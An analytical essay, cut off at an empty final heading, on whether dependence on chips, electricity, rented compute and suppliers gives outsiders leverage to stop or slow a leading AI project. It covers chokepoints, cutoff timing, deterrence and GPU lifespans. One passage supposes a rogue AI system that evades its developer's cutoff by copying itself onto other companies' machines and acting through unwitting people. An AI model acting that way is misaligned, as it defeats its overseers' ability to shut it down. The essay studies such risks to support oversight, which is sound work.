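# Whether physical dependence gives the rest of the world leverage over a leading AI project

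## What does a leading AI project need from the outside world?

A leading AI project is the company, state programme or AI system that is ahead of all others in AI capability. In 2026 the front-runners are companies, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and none of them could run for long on what it makes itself. Their models train and run on hundreds of thousands of specialised chips in data centres. Factories in East Asia make the chips and rely on machines from Europe, and the largest projects use as much electricity as a big city's households. Outsiders, meaning everyone the project depends on but does not control, therefore seem to have leverage, because they could withhold something it needs if it became dangerous. A deliberate stop of this kind is a cutoff. How much a cutoff could achieve depends first on what the project buys, from whom, and how soon losing it would affect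 the project.

### From lithography machine to data centre

Chipmakers print the finest patterns on AI chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that do this, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). ASML sold 17 EUV systems in the third quarter of 2026 for €4.1 billion, or roughly €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). ASML expects demand to exceed what it can build in both 2027 and 2028. Taiwan and South Korea together took 63% of its equipment sales that quarter, and the United States took 13%. ASML itself has 5,100 suppliers, according to its *Strategic report* for 2025, and only one of them, Carl Zeiss SMT in Germany, supplies the optics.

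NVIDIA, the largest seller of AI chips, owns no chip factories. According to the *Business* section of its annual report for the year to January 2026, the company designs its chips and relies on outside plants, such as those of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung, for the wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made. Using Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, avoids dependence on NVIDIA but hardly reduces dependence on TSMC. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, Google designs the architecture, and the American firm Broadcom does the physical design and places the manufacturing orders with TSMC.

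Estimates of TSMC's market share differ because they cover different markets. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026) puts its share of the market for making chips to other firms' designs at 75%, up from 71% in the second quarter of 2025, with Samsung at 6% and China's SMIC at 5%. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expects TSMC to have 44% in 2026 of a broader market that includes companies manufacturing their own designs. Neither figure isolates AI chips, but TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports that demand for AI processors kept TSMC's 5/4-nanometre and 3-nanometre production lines fully booked. A customer that lost its place on those lines would therefore struggle to find another.

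TSMC has competitors in making the most advanced chips. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometre chips to market early in 2026, ahead of TSMC. Those were a PC processor and a phone processor, however, and releasing one product first doesn't show that a company can make AI chips by the million. Counterpoint Research still regards Samsung's yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, as its main obstacle to winning advanced orders.

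Processors need very fast memory beside them to run large AI models. Three companies make practically all of this high-bandwidth memory. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% for the second quarter of 2026. SK Hynix had 64% a year earlier, so the three companies' shares can shift quickly even when no new supplier enters. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has reached 10% of the ordinary memory market but does not appear in the high-bandwidth figures.

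The next stage is packaging, which joins processor and memory into one unit. NVIDIA uses a technique called CoWoS, and TSMC has set a capacity target of 125,000 wafers a month for it, according to Zeng. Packaging used to attract little attention, but by the first quarter of 2026 Counterpoint Research (2026) described packaging capacity as an increasingly critical constraint on the whole AI supply chain.

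The supply chain involves more companies after the chips are packaged. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test the finished products, and firms such as Dell and Supermicro sell servers built around the chips. A typical NVIDIA rack links 72 AI chips in a liquid-cooled cabinet, and Epoch AI collects price estimates for it that range from $2.6 million to $3.5 million. The racks then go into data centres, where ownership is concentrated again. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the AI computing power that Epoch AI could trace at the end of 2025.

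*Chips and Chokepoints* (Regan, 2026) reports a February 2026 lecture in which Chris Miller, who wrote the history *Chip War*, said that no single country can produce even a moderately advanced chip alone. The United States has the largest share of the industry but still relies on Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China for critical links. Miller uses what he calls supply elasticity to distinguish real chokepoints from other imports. Reliance on a foreign good is a small worry if many firms make it or can quickly make more of it. Server assembly comes fairly close to this, while EUV machines are at the other extreme.

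A narrow link in the supply chain is convenient for outsiders because few parties have to agree, but refusing supply there affects more than one AI project. ASML can only withhold a machine from a chipmaker such as TSMC or Samsung, and every customer of that factory would suffer, including phone makers and carmakers. Selective refusal becomes possible further down the chain, where a chip designer, server maker or cloud company knows who the buyer is. By then the chips exist, and others can resell or smuggle them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, both on these grounds and because developers keep finding ways to do more with less hardware. Its evidence is about American controls on China, a very large buyer with its own chip industry and years to adapt. A single company refused by all its suppliers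 at once would have a harder time.

### How much hardware, and how much of everything else

Researchers usually measure AI hardware in H100-equivalents, named after the NVIDIA chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running.

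The best public estimates of individual projects' computing power are in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its median estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind and 1.19 million for Anthropic. The uncertainty is wide, and DeepMind could have had anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Even the largest project was running on roughly a ninth of the world's working AI chips. Cutting off the supply of new chips would leave the other eight-ninths available to any project that could buy, rent or seize them.

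These chips use a great deal of power. OpenAI's reported capacity rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. At full load, 1.9 gigawatts is about 46 gigawatt-hours a day. The chips use only about half of a data centre's electricity, and the servers, networking and building, including its cooling, use the rest. Cooling is necessary because nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, and chips that cannot shed it must slow down or stop.

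A leading AI project needs network links to join thousands of chips inside a data centre so they can work on one model, and to connect the data centre to users and other sites. It also needs replacements for parts that fail, and technicians to fit them. All of this takes money. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, around three times its 2025 budget, and cannot do so without customers, investors and lenders.

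### Stock inputs and flow inputs

The effect of a cutoff depends most on whether the input is a stock or a flow. A stock input, such as chips, remains usable after delivery, so a project that is cut off keeps what it has and loses only the ability to add to it or replace it. A flow input, such as electricity, is used up as it arrives, so the project loses the use of it as soon as any reserve runs out.

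A little arithmetic makes the difference plain. Let $K_t$ be installed compute in year $t$, that is, the AI chips a project already has running. Let $I_t$ be the chips that arrive during the year and $d$ the fraction that fail or retire. Then

$$K_{t+1} = (1-d)\,K_t + I_t .$$

A chip cutoff sets $I_t$ to zero and leaves $(1-d)K_t$ in place. Since Epoch AI thinks a working life of three to six years likely, $d$ is modest. The compute that can actually run, $R_t$, also depends on the power available, $P_t$, and on the power $p$ that each unit of compute needs:

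$$R_t = \min\left(K_t,\; P_t/p\right).$$

A power cutoff sets $P_t$ to zero, and $R_t$ goes to zero with it however large $K_t$ may be.

OpenAI had an estimated 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later. If it had received no new chips from New Year's Day 2025, it would have ended that year with a little under 386,000, less than a quarter of what it reached. That would have been a heavy loss, but OpenAI would have kept training and serving models throughout. Without electricity, it would have stopped by the time its backup power ran out.

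Most needs mix the two kinds, as the table shows.

| What the project needs | Who can withhold it | Stock or flow |
|---|---|---|
| Chips it owns | Chip designers, TSMC, memory makers, exporting governments | Stock |
| Chips it rents | Cloud companies | Flow |
| Electricity | Utilities, generators, fuel suppliers | Flow |
| Cooling | Equipment makers, water utilities | Stock for the plant, flow for the water |
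| Network links | Equipment makers, telecoms carriers | Stock for the hardware, flow for the connection |
| Spare parts | Manufacturers and their distributors | Flow that a project can stockpile |
| Technicians | Employees and contractors | Flow |
| Money | Customers, investors, lenders | Flow, with some reserves |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. A project that owns its chips can keep using them if new shipments stop, but one that rents them depends on continuous service, which the provider can end without interrupting power or chip shipments. Google DeepMind doesn't depend on an outside provider in this way because its parent company owns an enormous fleet of hardware. Two projects with similar amounts of compute can therefore differ greatly in how exposed they are to outside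 pressure.

The distinction between stocks and flows also applies further up the supply chain. An EUV machine is a stock input for TSMC, which could keep printing chips with the machines it has if ASML stopped selling it new ones. But ASML also took in €3.29 billion in the third quarter of 2026 from servicing and upgrading installed machines, and that work is closer to a flow.

### Who the outsiders are

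For an American company, the outsiders include foreign suppliers, its own government and rival states. The foreign suppliers are mostly firms in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and they answer to their own governments as well as to their customers. The company's home government has authority over the power grid, the landlords and the courts, and it can stop a project without foreign help. If the leading project is a state programme, that government is part of the project, which may remove the nearest outsider that controls a flow input such as electricity.

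A rival state that sells little to the project may still be able to put pressure on its suppliers. The clearest case so far is the US use of export controls against China. The US government restricted exports of top AI chips to China in August 2022 and widened the rules in 2023. In April 2025 it extended licensing to the H20, a weaker chip that NVIDIA had been selling there, and NVIDIA took a $4.5 billion charge as a result. By the end of its 2026 financial year, NVIDIA considered itself effectively shut out of China's market for data-centre computing. Beijing contributed to this by discouraging Chinese customers from buying. Washington has also wavered, allowing some sales to China again under licence, and Chatham House points out that each change disrupts planning in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, whose firms supply other parts of the chip supply chain.

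A project run by people has owners whom governments can sue or bargain with, and employees who can refuse to work. The project could also be an AI system pursuing its own aims against the wishes of the company that built it. The system would need the same chips and power, but its developer, which pays for the electricity, would become an outsider. The developer would probably be the outsider best placed to cut it off, as long as the developer's staff knew where the system was running. The system would have to obtain repairs and money through people, some of whom might not know whom they were working for. If it had copied itself onto other companies' machines, cutting off its developer would not affect those copies.

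### Dominance, sudden or gradual

To work, a supply cutoff has to take effect before the project gains a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in technology and power large enough to dominate the rest of the world. A project with that advantage could force its suppliers to resume deliveries, or take what it needed.

On the sudden takeover view, one project could go from ordinary to dominant in weeks or months, for instance because its AI systems rapidly improved their own software. Chips already installed would last through that period, so outsiders would have to act quickly, through an input the project needs continuously.

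In a gradual takeoff, AI capability and its economic effects would grow continuously across many actors, so rivals would have comparable systems along the way. The leading project would still need new chips, new power stations and paying customers for years, which would give outsiders time to decide whether to keep providing them.

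## What has to happen for that dependence to constrain the project?

A leading project could depend on outsiders for every chip and every watt and still ignore them, if they noticed the danger late, could not agree on what to do, or withheld something it could live without for long enough. The claim that dependence gives outsiders leverage therefore rests on several premises:

1. The project needs something that outsiders control and that it cannot quickly replace.
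2. Outsiders realise early enough that they must stop or slow the project.
3. Enough of them agree to withhold what it needs, and do so.
4. The loss stops or seriously slows the project before it can defeat the outsiders or do without them.
5. Therefore, outsiders can constrain the project.

The supply chain makes it easy to accept that the project needs things it cannot make. The other premises are about time, so they can be written as one line of arithmetic.

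### The inequality

Start the clock when the project first becomes dangerous enough that well-informed outsiders would want to stop or slow it. Notice time, $T_n$, is how long outsiders take to realise this. Coordination time, $T_c$, is how long they then take to agree on a cutoff and impose it. Binding time, $T_b$, is how long the cutoff takes after that to stop or seriously slow the project. The window, $W$, is the time left before the project no longer needs outsiders or can defeat them. The cutoff works if

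$$T_n + T_c + T_b < W .$$

In an example with invented numbers, outsiders take 3 months to notice and 2 to agree, and the window is 12 months. They refuse the project new chips, but the refusal takes 24 months to constrain it. That happens in month 29, which is 17 months too late. Better intelligence or faster diplomacy would not have helped, because 24 months is already longer than the window. If the outsiders had cut off the electricity instead, and the project had no backup, its chips would have stopped in month 5, with 7 months to spare. Any cutoff that took effect in under 7 months would also have worked. With a 4-month window, even the power cut would fail, because the outsiders would still be negotiating when the window closed.

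The period of dependence can differ from one input to another. A project with its own power station no longer depends on outside electricity, but it may need other people's chips for years.

### What closes the window

A state programme with a large enough lead could close the window by force, though nuclear weapons are the main obstacle. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) doubt that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, would easily disarm a nuclear power. The weapons are simple devices not connected to any network, and some are on submarines hundreds of feet down in a vast ocean. They allow that AI might find a way to hack the systems that transmit launch orders. A state that feared this could let more officers order a launch, or build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone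 keeps cancelling it. Either measure would make an accidental war more likely.

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said that to prevent nuclear retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy every weapon at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build defences able to stop whatever survived. Submarines are the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radar, background noise hides a quiet hull, and one boat can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single boat could make the attack fail. Nobody can rehearse such a strike. Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation either, since British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister for use if the government has been destroyed.

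Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on how fast AI progress becomes military advantage and how fast rivals adapt. Rivals would see a state filling the ocean with sensors and could respond, but they might not see it using better software to analyse data it already collects. A very fast takeoff could therefore leave an arsenal vulnerable before its owner knew.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is more worried. He argues that arsenals have survived because neutralising them costs too much, and that AI could lower that cost. Missile defence isn't worth buying when it takes a $10 million interceptor to stop a $1 million missile, but it would be if automated engineering cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000. Cheap satellites could look for submarines by radar and laser, and underwater drones could follow the submarines. Pimpale's forecast that AI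 could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s relies on AI learning aerospace engineering about as well as it has learned programming. Even if he is right, the attacker would need years of launches and factory work, which outsiders could watch and might refuse to supply, so his argument gives little support to the idea of dominance within weeks.

But nuclear weapons protect the countries that own them better than they protect the chip supply. Goldstein and Salib point out that nuclear powers don't generally threaten to use their weapons over proxy wars. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands have no nuclear weapons of their own. A state far ahead in AI might coerce one of them without threatening any nuclear power's survival, and the chance to cut off its chips would then be lost even though every nuclear arsenal was intact. Retaliation is also a weaker threat against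 an AI system pursuing its own aims, because it has no population to protect, although it would still lose data centres and power lines.

A leader might also escape outside pressure through growth. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes a lead that reinforces itself. Better AI leads to wider use, wider use brings experience and income, and income buys more hardware, until the follower cannot close the gap. Sytsma distinguishes this advantage from the power to coerce. Winter-Levy's example illustrates the difference: the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output and still can't make it give up what it cares about most. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* tentatively suggests that economic growth alone could nevertheless bring a decisive strategic advantage,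 without aggression or any breach of international norms. In that case outsiders might never see a hostile act that would justify a cutoff.

Sytsma simulates a leading and a following bloc. The gap in the quality of their AI, $\Delta x$, changes according to

$$\frac{d\,\Delta x}{dt} = \phi + \lambda_x\,\Delta x + \beta\,\Delta z ,$$

where $\phi$ is the leader's initial advantage, which fades, $\Delta z$ is the gap in how widely the two blocs use AI, and $\beta$ is how much they learn from using it. If $\lambda_x$ is positive, the quality gap widens by itself, and Sytsma classes the run as an intelligence explosion. If it is negative, imitation wears the lead down, though learning and reinvestment can still outpace the erosion.

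Sytsma then took the runs in which the leader became 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years, and let the follower intervene once the leader was five times richer. The intervention closest to a cutoff, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's advanced chips and its ability to build more infrastructure. The table gives the share of these runs in which it prevented the 100-fold gap.

| Type of run | Weak denial | Medium denial | Strong denial |
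|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | 3.0% | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| No intelligence explosion | 30.1% | 67.5% | 92.8% |

Denial works well when the lead depends on buying hardware and poorly when improvements in AI quality speed up further improvements. The percentages are not forecasts, because Sytsma drew the model's parameters from deliberately wide ranges, assumed that AI can fully replace human labour, and left out alliances and military responses. Only about 80 of the roughly 2,000 runs that reached the 100-fold gap did so without an intelligence explosion. In the model, even strong denial slows the leader's investment and learning without halting its data centres, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of a power cut.

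Finally, a project can end outsiders' leverage by making what it used to buy. Once it passes the self-sufficiency threshold, losing outside supply no longer stops it from running and growing. It can reach that threshold without defeating anyone.

### How likely is the whole chain?

Each step can be likely even when all of them together are unlikely. Suppose there is a 70% chance each that outsiders notice in time, that they agree in time and that the cutoff binds in time. If these steps are independent, the chance that all three happen is $0.7^3$, or about 34%.

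In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney does a similar calculation for sabotage instead of supply. He examines mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the theory that states will attack a rival's AI project before it reaches superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field. He gives a 70% chance that China comes to expect near-total loss of power if the United States gets there alone, a 60% chance that China then attacks American AI projects, and a 60% chance that the United States then backs down. The chance that all three happen is therefore about 25%.

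Delaney describes the premises as largely independent, but multiplying their probabilities doesn't require that, because he estimates each one on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. His definition of an attack matters more. He counts China as having attacked only if the attacks delay American AI by at least six months. A six-month delay therefore requires only that China is afraid and attacks, which has a combined probability of 42% on his estimates. The 25% is the chance that both happen and the United States also gives way.

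The 34% figure assumes that the three steps are independent. If each step has a 70% chance, the chance of all three could be as low as 10%, if no two steps fail together, or as high as 70%, if they always fail together. A public AI disaster would raise the chance of all three because it would both alert outsiders and unite them. If there is a 50% chance of such a disaster, and each step has a 95% chance of success with one and 45% without, each step still succeeds 70% of the time on average. But all three succeed about 47% of the time, if the steps are otherwise independent. The steps can also work against each other. For example, very fast progress might frighten governments into acting but leave them less time to act.

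Treating the steps as separate requirements is also stricter than the inequality, under which outsiders can make up for slow agreement if their cutoff constrains the project quickly.

### Advance agreement, threats and slower progress

Outsiders can start negotiating before the alarm. If governments and suppliers agreed in advance what would trigger a cutoff and who would do what, the two months of coordination in the example might shrink to days. Sytsma recommends preparing options beforehand for a similar reason. In runs with an intelligence explosion, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps if it came early, compared with 11.5% if it began only after a five-fold gap had opened. Sytsma sums up the results as "timing dominates intensity", which fits those runs better than the ones without an explosion. In the latter, strong denial worked about equally well across the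 early starting points, and its strength made a very large difference.

Quick agreement would take at most two months off the 17-month shortfall in the chip example. To constrain the project by month 12, outsiders would have to begin the refusal a year before the project became dangerous. It would then be a standing restriction, much like American export controls on China, and they would have to bear its costs before the project had done anything alarming. Outsiders must also be able to see when an agreed trigger has been met. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call for an international moratorium that states would enforce by airstrike if necessary. The proposal assumes that there is some level of AI progress that others can monitor and interrupt in time to prevent what comes next.

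Threats may work before any cutoff binds, or without one. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the theory that Delaney examines, and argue that capable states would probably threaten to sabotage any project that seemed about to endanger their survival. One state can make that threat by itself, so coordination time largely disappears. The project, however, has to believe it. Let $q$ be the probability, in the project's own estimate, that outsiders carry out the threat and that it hurts before the window closes. If the project would lose $L$ in that case and expects to gain $G$ by pressing on, the threat deters it when

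$$qL > G .$$

Binding time therefore still matters, because it affects $q$. A project sure that it will need its suppliers for only 12 more months can ignore a cutoff that takes 24 months to bind, but one unsure how long it will need them has more reason to be careful. Outsiders' reputations also affect $q$. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, and he thinks gradual escalation, beginning with cyberattacks, could show that a state was serious.

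A cutoff that only slows the project also gives outsiders more time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models time horizons, the length of software task, in human working time, that AI agents can complete at a given success rate. In the model, time horizons grow in proportion to the compute used for research and training, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, which imply slower growth from about 2028, the model predicts that AI will complete month-long tasks at a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, it predicts a delay of seven years relative to the simple trend. The model fits two families of language models fairly well, but the researchers do not regard this as decisive.

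The inequality can take account of this. If a cutoff immediately reduces progress to a fraction $s$ of its old pace, the remaining window stretches by $1/s$, and the cutoff works if

$$T_b < \frac{W - T_n - T_c}{s} .$$

In the example, outsiders impose the chip cutoff with 7 months left. If progress then ran at half its old pace, those 7 months would become 14 and the window would close in month 19, 10 months before the cutoff binds. For the cutoff to bind before the window closes, the pace would have to fall at once to less than 29% of what it was. A chip refusal is unlikely to cause such a sudden drop, because installed chips keep running and progress would slow gradually. Progress may not slow at all in a software intelligence explosion, in which AI accelerates progress by improving its own software without new chips. Whitfill and colleagues exclude that possibility by assuming that computing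 power for experiments, not research labour, limits progress in algorithms.

### Stopping, slowing and bargaining

How much leverage outsiders need depends on what they want. To stop a project, they must withhold an input it needs continuously, such as electricity or rented computing, until the danger has passed. Stopping the project is probably the only useful aim against an AI system pursuing its own ends, since outsiders would have little reason to trust what it promised in return for electricity.

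Slowing a project takes less than stopping it, but the value of the delay depends on what people do with it, such as making AI safer, catching up or negotiating a treaty. In Sytsma's intelligence-explosion runs, strong denial usually failed to prevent the 100-fold gap but delayed it by an average of 1.3 years. That would be a failure for a government trying to stop the leader, but it might be enough for one that needed a year to finish a treaty.

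To get a bargain, outsiders have to make refusing their terms worse for the project than accepting them. The terms might be inspections, a limit on training runs or shared access to the technology. A cutoff can do that well before it stops any work. A company refused new chips could keep running, but its investors and lenders would react within days. Outsiders must also be able to turn the supply back on, or the project gains nothing by conceding. They can restore electricity and cloud service quickly, whereas a bombed data centre would take much longer to replace.

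A state programme is less exposed to investors and harder to influence. Winter-Levy argues that when nuclear powers bargain, resolve matters more than resources. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited influence over Russia on issues that matter enough to the Russians. Outsiders might get a government to accept inspections or a slower schedule, but they would find it much harder to make it abandon a project it believed its survival depended on.

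## How long would installed AI chips keep working without replacements?

Without new chips, a project's computing power shrinks only as the installed ones fail. Estimates of how long AI chips last range from one year to more than eight, partly because people use "lifespan" in two senses. A chip's physical life ends when it breaks for good, while its economic life ends when the owner would make more money by replacing it, usually while it still works.

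### Broken or merely out of date

Most of the public dispute is about economic life, because it affects reported profits. Companies spread the cost of a server over the years they expect to use it, so a longer assumed life means a smaller cost each year. According to theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, Amazon, Google and Microsoft extended their cloud businesses' schedules from three or four years to six by about 2023. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reports investor Michael Burry's estimate that big technology companies will understate these costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Alpine Macro, an investment research firm, replied that old chips stay useful because demand for running finished models is strong and better software makes the chips faster. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* forecasts that schedules will shorten only to five years.

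NVIDIA, which has an interest in the answer, argues that owners can resell old chips or move them to lighter work. Mihir Kshirsagar, in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, doubts that there are enough buyers. Each new generation does more work per watt, so in a data centre with limited electricity, an old chip uses power that a new one could do more with. Once a chip's electricity and cooling cost more than its work sells for, the owner saves money by switching it off.

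A cutoff greatly weakens this argument, because the project has no new chips to give the electricity to. The electricity also costs little compared with the chip's rental price. Kshirsagar puts the rental price of an H100 in December 2025 at $2.10 an hour, down from a peak of more than $8. If the chip and its share of the server and cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, and a kilowatt-hour costs 10 cents, running it costs 14 cents an hour. The rental price could fall by another 93% before it failed to cover the electricity. A project that expected to dominate the world within a year would run the chip at almost any price. The loss rate that matters under a cutoff is therefore the rate of physical failure.

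### Where the short estimates come from

Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* reported that GPUs, the type of chip NVIDIA sells for AI, last one to two years under typical cloud workloads and three at most. The source was an unnamed Google architect, quoted on social media by an anonymous investor. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced the quote and suspects it came from a service that pays industry insiders hundreds of dollars an hour for interviews, which gives them a reason to sound certain. Google called the architect's remarks inaccurate, according to GIXtools' *Do data center CPUs have shorter lifespans?*, though Google rents out AI chips and so has a commercial reason to dispute them. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* still repeats the architect's estimate.

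The often-quoted failure rate of 9% a year has a better origin. TrendForce relayed a calculation from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days, of which 148 came from faulty GPUs and 72 from their high-bandwidth memory. Annualising those 220 gives

$$\frac{148+72}{16{,}384}\times\frac{365}{54}\approx 9.1\% .$$

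The arithmetic is correct, although the same table gives the 148 faulty GPUs as 30.1% of interruptions when they are 35%. The counts add up to 419, so the percentage is probably the mistake. TrendForce's figure of 27% after three years is three times 9%. If the 9% applies each year only to chips that still work, the three-year loss is about 25%. That would leave three-quarters of the chips working when the unnamed architect expected them all to be dead.

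The calculation wrongly counts every interruption as a dead chip. In a large training run the chips work in step, so an error on one can stop them all. Software then finds the faulty server, sets it aside and restarts the run from its last saved copy. Meta's engineers needed to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from ByteDance, where 9,600 GPUs produced 38,236 explicit failures over three months while training still made progress 97% of the time. If each failure had destroyed a chip, ByteDance would have had to replace the whole cluster about four times in those three months.

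One defective machine can also cause many interruptions. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs, where engineers traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to just seven servers. That job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, compared with about 3.8 for the Llama 3 run if each of its servers held eight chips. Faulty GPUs and their memory caused 205 of the later job's 678 interruptions. Annualised the same way as before, that is about 3% a year, compared with 9% for the Llama 3 run.

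Salpekar and colleagues credit the fall in GPU faults to work on specific defects and to faster isolation of malfunctioning chips. An isolated chip no longer causes interruptions but may be dead, so interruption counts can understate chip losses as well as overstate them.

### Chips that operators replaced

Records of actual replacements are a better guide, but few are public. One of the most detailed comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 1,056 A100 and H100 chips. Over 895 days, the A100s had 14,821 critical errors, and operators replaced four chips that would no longer start. Over 146 days, the H100s had 1,821 critical errors, and operators replaced two chips whose memory had failed beyond repair. That is roughly 0.4% of the A100s and 0.8% of the H100s a year. Six replacements are too few for a precise rate, and the H100s' true rate could plausibly be as high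 as 3% a year.

The A100s and H100s had different weak points. On the A100s, the worst was a small processor that manages the chip's internal operations. It had 3,857 errors, and more than 99% of them left the chip unusable until someone reset it. The links between chips had 1,922 errors, 42% of which affected more than one chip. Both problems almost disappeared on the H100s, where memory became the main weakness. Uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per chip as on the A100s, mostly because an H100 has more than twice as much memory. Each chip has 512 spare rows of memory to replace bad ones, and the hardware's recovery features limited the damage from 92% of the errors.

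Errors on Delta did much more harm to running jobs than to the hardware. Every job that hit a timeout in the housekeeping processor failed, as did about 54% of those that hit a link error. Servers were then out of service for an average of 0.9 hours if they held A100s and 2.2 hours if they held H100s. In a simulation of a month-long job that needed all 608 of Delta's H100s, keeping the job running 99.9% of the time took 31 spare chips, or 5% extra. If recovery took only five minutes, 2% was enough. Real projects keep similar reserves. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports training on 60 servers with four in reserve, and having hardware trouble almost every week. A project under a cutoff could set aside the same share of its chips. These spares cover for servers under repair, so their number is weak evidence of how fast chips fail permanently.

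### Fleets that have grown old

Goedecke gives several examples of chips staying in service for years. Google says it has eight-year-old TPUs in constant use, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, which NVIDIA introduced in 2020. Both companies benefit if people believe these claims, because they rent out old chips and have told investors to expect six years of use. A server that is still in service may also contain replacement chips. The Summit supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran more than 27,000 NVIDIA chips from 2018 to 2024, and Goedecke found no sign that the laboratory had bought a second set, though a replacement log would be stronger evidence.

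Summit's predecessor, Titan, which ran from 2012 to 2019 and blew cold air upwards through stacked cages of chips, has a proper survival record. Goedecke reports that more than 95% of the GPUs in the bottom cage survived three years. After six years, survival was above 90% in that cage's two best-cooled positions and above 60% in its worst position. Those rates are equivalent to annual losses of at most about 2% and 8%, so cooling changed GPU lifespans by several years. *SSH-Net* (2026) covers 19,319 Titan GPUs from all the cages and reports that 4,220 of them, or 22%, had either a memory error too large to correct automatically or a lost connection to the server's main processor. According to *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), either fault could lead operators to replace the GPU, though it did not always mean that the chip was beyond use.

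Titan's average can't safely be applied to AI chips. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) analyses only Titan's older batch of GPUs, because including the rest would have biased the estimates. Titan's chips also drew less power than today's and did scientific work. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that heavy AI training can expose defects that factory tests miss. Nobody has yet observed a large fleet of H100s, which NVIDIA first shipped in late 2022, over five years of use.

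GPUs in some early AI clusters failed much more often. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports one to two GPU failures a week among the 384 GPUs that trained a model called BLOOM. That would be an annual loss of 14% to 27% if every failure had been permanent, which is doubtful. An annual loss of 20% is therefore a pessimistic assumption, 9% is still somewhat high, and 3% fits the recent records best.

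### Half-lives

If a constant fraction $d$ of the chips fails each year, the time until half of them are gone is

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-d)} .$$

| Annual loss | Left after 1 year | Left after 3 years | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97% | 91% | 23 years |
| 9% | 91% | 75% | 7 years |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 3 years |

The formula ignores ageing, so the 23 years should not be taken literally. If the annual loss started at 3% and grew by half every year, about half the chips would be gone after six years. Ageing matters much less over the first two years, when total losses would be under 8%.

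If OpenAI lost 9% of its chips each year, its estimated stock at the end of 2025 would take 16 years to shrink to its size a year earlier. Even at 20% it would take almost seven years, provided that the companies it rents from kept serving it. If outsiders refused to supply new chips for 12 months, the project would lose between 3% and 20% of its hardware and would also miss the growth that new chips would have brought.

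### When parts, support and technicians stop too

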